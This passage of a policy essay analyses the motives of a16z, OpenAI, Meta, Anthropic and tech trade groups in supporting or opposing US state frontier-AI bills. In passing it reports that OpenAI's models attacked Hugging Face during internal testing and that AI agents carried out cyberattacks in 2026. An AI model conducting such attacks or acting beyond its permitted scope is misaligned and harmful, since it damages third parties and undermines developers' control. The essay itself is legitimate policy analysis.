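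Labenz's main reply was that some harms are irreversible. If a laboratory leaked a virus that killed ten million people, fining it afterwards would achieve very little. Perault answered that governments had not shut down dangerous virus research after COVID, because the same research helps to fight viruses. This misses the point, because the bills don't ban AI research. The question is whether a developer doing something dangerous should have to take or disclose precautions. Perault also admitted he didn't know how governments regulate biological research, so the comparison gives his position little support.

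The hammer comparison also fails when nobody outside the company is using the model. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before there was a product or a customer to regulate. a16z could reply that existing law still covers such cases. Jefferson Public Radio reported that California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If he wins under general law, that would support a16z's view that the state doesn't need special rules to punish a developer, although the case began only after the attacks.

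a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* states the principle in a more cautious form. It recommends regulating use over development "until AI's marginal risks are better understood". On this version, evidence should eventually change the firm's mind, and an attack by models still in testing looks like relevant evidence.

The principle also helps separate a16z's view of state laws from its view of regulation in general. Concern about precedent explains why the firm fights so hard in the states, but not why its federal proposals are so limited. a16z's *Who Regulates AI* warned that a single large state "could set the rules for the nation", and its *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* said that a patchwork of state laws on development would get in the way of a national strategy. If precedent were the firm's only concern, it should accept duties like SB 53's from Congress. But in Marketplace's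 *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), Perault argued against state-by-state rules and also wanted regulators to stay far away from model development. The firm's later federal proposals offered only basic disclosures.

The use principle doesn't fit a16z's response to California's SB 813 well. The bill offered some legal protection to developers that obtained certification. Perault told The Cognitive Revolution that there were "lots of promising things about it" and that changes to make it workable for small companies would bring a16z closer to support. But SB 813 was a state bill about developers, so a16z should have been wary of it under both the use principle and a precedent strategy. The contradiction is smaller because the firm was still exploring the bill and certification was voluntary. Still, Perault praised the bill for dealing with developers' liability,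 as one would expect if a16z were acting out of commercial interest.

### Accelerationism in a16z's writings

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the firm, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) before Wiener introduced SB 1047. In it, he endorsed accelerationism by name and defined it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths and that letting people die when AI could have saved them was "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk", "risk management" and "trust and safety" among the names for what he called a campaign against technology.

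Somebody who believed all this would probably oppose SB 53 even if compliance cost nothing, because the law requires developers to write about catastrophic risk and the manifesto presents talk of such risk as part of the problem. The firm's later writing has a similar tone. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* complained that some policymakers treat builders "as a risk to contain rather than a force to empower", and the summary of another podcast said that "doomerism" had captured the debate about AI.

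The manifesto is still limited evidence of why a16z opposed a particular bill, because it is one founder's essay and the firm's policy staff argue differently. It also carries a notice that the views are the individual's and not the firm's, but that matters less because Perault's policy essay carries the same notice. The policy staff discuss competition, constitutional law and costs, and Perault told The Cognitive Revolution that he would not have done his job if the result were no AI policy. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* says that Congress "can and should" design a framework that protects individuals and families. An accelerationist who followed the manifesto literally would be unlikely to ask for that, although a framework that barely restricted development would do accelerationism little harm.

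The evidence does not suggest that Andreessen wants AI to replace people. He wrote that machines work for humans and that people will always be "the masters of technology". He wanted the world's population to grow to 50 billion or more and counted "depopulation" among his enemies. He borrowed the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land, whose accelerationism is much less friendly to humanity, and listed Land among the movement's "patron saints". But the list also includes Adam Smith and Andy Warhol, so it is a poor guide to what Andreessen believes about any one subject. Critics can argue that racing ahead makes a loss of human control more likely, which would be a reason to think he is wrong about the risk but not evidence that he hopes for that outcome.

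Ideology is easier to identify in opponents that don't invest in AI. The free-market R Street Institute signed joint letters against both SB 1047 and RAISE, which suggests that some opponents object to this kind of regulation on principle. a16z's motives are harder to separate because its beliefs and investments mostly give it reason to support the same policies.

### a16z's investments

a16z has been open about its commercial stake. In 2024 it told Wiener that its funds had investments in nearly 100 AI development firms and that it had more than $35 billion in committed capital. Perault said that rules that left only a handful of companies at the frontier would mean "we can't invest in startups to grow". The firm has described its position on open models as "not just ideology, but business strategy".

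Commercial interests don't all favour deregulation. Perault pointed out that an a16z fund lasts ten years, so a boom followed by public harm and a crash would hurt its returns. The firm therefore has a reason to want people to trust AI products. But it has less reason to guard against catastrophes, because investors can lose only what they invested, while most of the damage would fall on other people.

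SB 53 requires very little of a typical start-up, so a16z's opposition makes more sense if the firm expects the rules to grow stricter and its companies to grow large enough to be covered than if it wants to avoid the law's immediate costs. In that case, commercial interest and concern about precedent are the same explanation, since a16z would be fighting a mild law to protect future profits.

Positions on liability are clearer evidence of motive. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* argued that if plaintiffs keep winning cases over general-purpose tools that other people misused, damages could suppress AI development and leave it to the richest companies. This is a reasonable concern, but it is hard to reconcile with the firm's main principle that the law should deal with harm after it happens instead of regulating developers beforehand. If courts also rarely held developers responsible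 for misuse, a careless developer would face little pressure at either stage.

### OpenAI and Meta

Objections to the text of the bills explain very little of OpenAI's reactions. In 2024 it criticised California's right to set the rules more than the rules themselves, and in 2026 it testified for SB 315 even though the bill requires yearly audits. Ideology explains even less, since OpenAI has asked for mandatory national rules and for stricter rules in California.

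A precedent strategy fits OpenAI's position in 2024, when it warned of a patchwork and wanted Congress to act, but not its current efforts to get matching laws through several states. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the same change in the company's negotiations over a Californian chatbot law. Stan argued that OpenAI's positions have consistently depended on "who holds the pen", which would explain why it resists rules that others write and supports rules that it helps to shape.

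Commercial interest best explains the details. OpenAI accepted disclosure rules that matched what it already did and backed the Illinois bill that would have limited its liability for catastrophes, though it later disowned the liability provision. It also disagreed with Anthropic over the Massachusetts proposal for evaluators to judge how dangerous the models themselves are. The main evidence against this explanation is that OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models during training, which would add to its own duties.

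The recommendations of Newsom's panel would be a harder test for OpenAI. Besides the shutdown power, the panel suggested that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so companies would no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A company that supported audits mainly because it could choose the auditor would probably oppose this change. From 7 December, lawmakers can introduce bills based on the recommendations.

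Commercial interest does not fully explain Anthropic's positions. Supporting SB 53 required little of the company, but in 2024 it proposed that developers, including itself, share liability if a weak safety protocol contributed to a catastrophe. It also appears to support the Massachusetts evaluations. A company that cared only about its own costs would be unlikely to do either.

Meta's record fits more than one explanation. It objected to SB 1047 mainly because of open-source models and missing standards, and it registered no position on SB 53, which has no release ban. That is consistent with objections to the text. But Meta then funded super PACs to counter state AI laws, which looks more like concern about precedent. Both explanations could be true, because a company may tolerate one state's law and still oppose having separate laws in all fifty states. Meta also runs social networks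 and chatbots that children use, which gives it other reasons to fight state AI laws, so its election spending may have little to do with frontier models. A clear position on the FRONTIER Act would be better evidence of Meta's motives than its silence on SB 53 or its donations.

### The trade associations

The CalChamber coalition is the best example of opposition that changed with the text of the bills. It stopped objecting to kill switches once they were no longer in the text and asked for specific changes to SB 53, and far fewer of its former allies registered opposition. In Illinois, TechNet and CCIA focused on audits, the bill's main addition to the earlier laws. CCIA's arguments softened more than its demands, since it still asked for a veto of the whole bill.

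The level of government seems to have mattered more to BSA. It opposed SB 53 but supported a federal draft that included audits, one of the things it had disliked in California. This fits a precedent strategy, but an association that sincerely thinks national markets need national rules would do the same. BSA's letters are also consistent with that belief, so calling its position a strategy would require evidence of what the association said in private.

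The weight that preference deserves depends partly on whether the patchwork is real. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cited an Institute for Family Studies survey of the 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. Many of the rest funded research, created task forces or dealt with the government's own use of AI. The number of state bills, which the White House liked to quote, is therefore a poor measure of the burden on developers.

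The frontier laws do differ in places. lockestep1776 pointed out that New York's deadline for reporting a critical incident is shorter than California's, so a developer subject to both laws will follow New York's. New York has in effect set the rule for a California company. Meeting the shorter deadline satisfies both laws, so this is a much better example of one state setting national policy than of states making contradictory demands.

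The text of the bills explains the positions of Chamber of Progress and CTA less well than those of the other associations. Both opposed SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 315 in some form, and both sometimes criticised provisions that the bills didn't contain. CTA urged Illinois to wait for results from other states, so it may believe that state regulation is premature. Chamber of Progress preferred rules on misuse, as did a16z, which was one of its partners. Chamber of Progress's letters don't show whether it was defending its partners' interests or its own beliefs.

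### What else changed between 2024 and 2026

Industry practice changed along with the bills. By 2025 the leading developers already published safety frameworks, so a law requiring them cost less than it would have a year earlier. The American Innovators Network argued against RAISE in its campaign material by saying that many developers already followed internal safety protocols, which the act would duplicate. If so, compliance should have been fairly cheap for those developers, which weakens the network's warning about crushing costs.

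The political alternatives had also changed. In 2024, opponents of state laws could hope Congress would soon replace or block them. By the end of 2025, the Senate had rejected a moratorium, and nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a letter against limits on state AI laws, as The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* reported. A company that disliked SB 53 as much as SB 1047 might still have stopped fighting because it expected to lose, or because a mild law seemed the best way to avoid a harsh one.

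The attacks by AI agents in 2026 made public opposition to regulation more embarrassing, especially for OpenAI. They can't explain OpenAI's support for SB 315, because it testified for that bill before the Hugging Face attack. They better explain what it asked of California in August.

Public statements are also an imperfect guide to motives. Lobbyists choose arguments that might persuade a governor, and harm to start-ups is a more persuasive argument than harm to their own fund. The start-up argument may still be sincere, and a lobbyist can believe both. Perault explained a16z's policy to The Cognitive Revolution partly by the economics of its funds and partly by the benefits of innovation, apparently without seeing any conflict between them.
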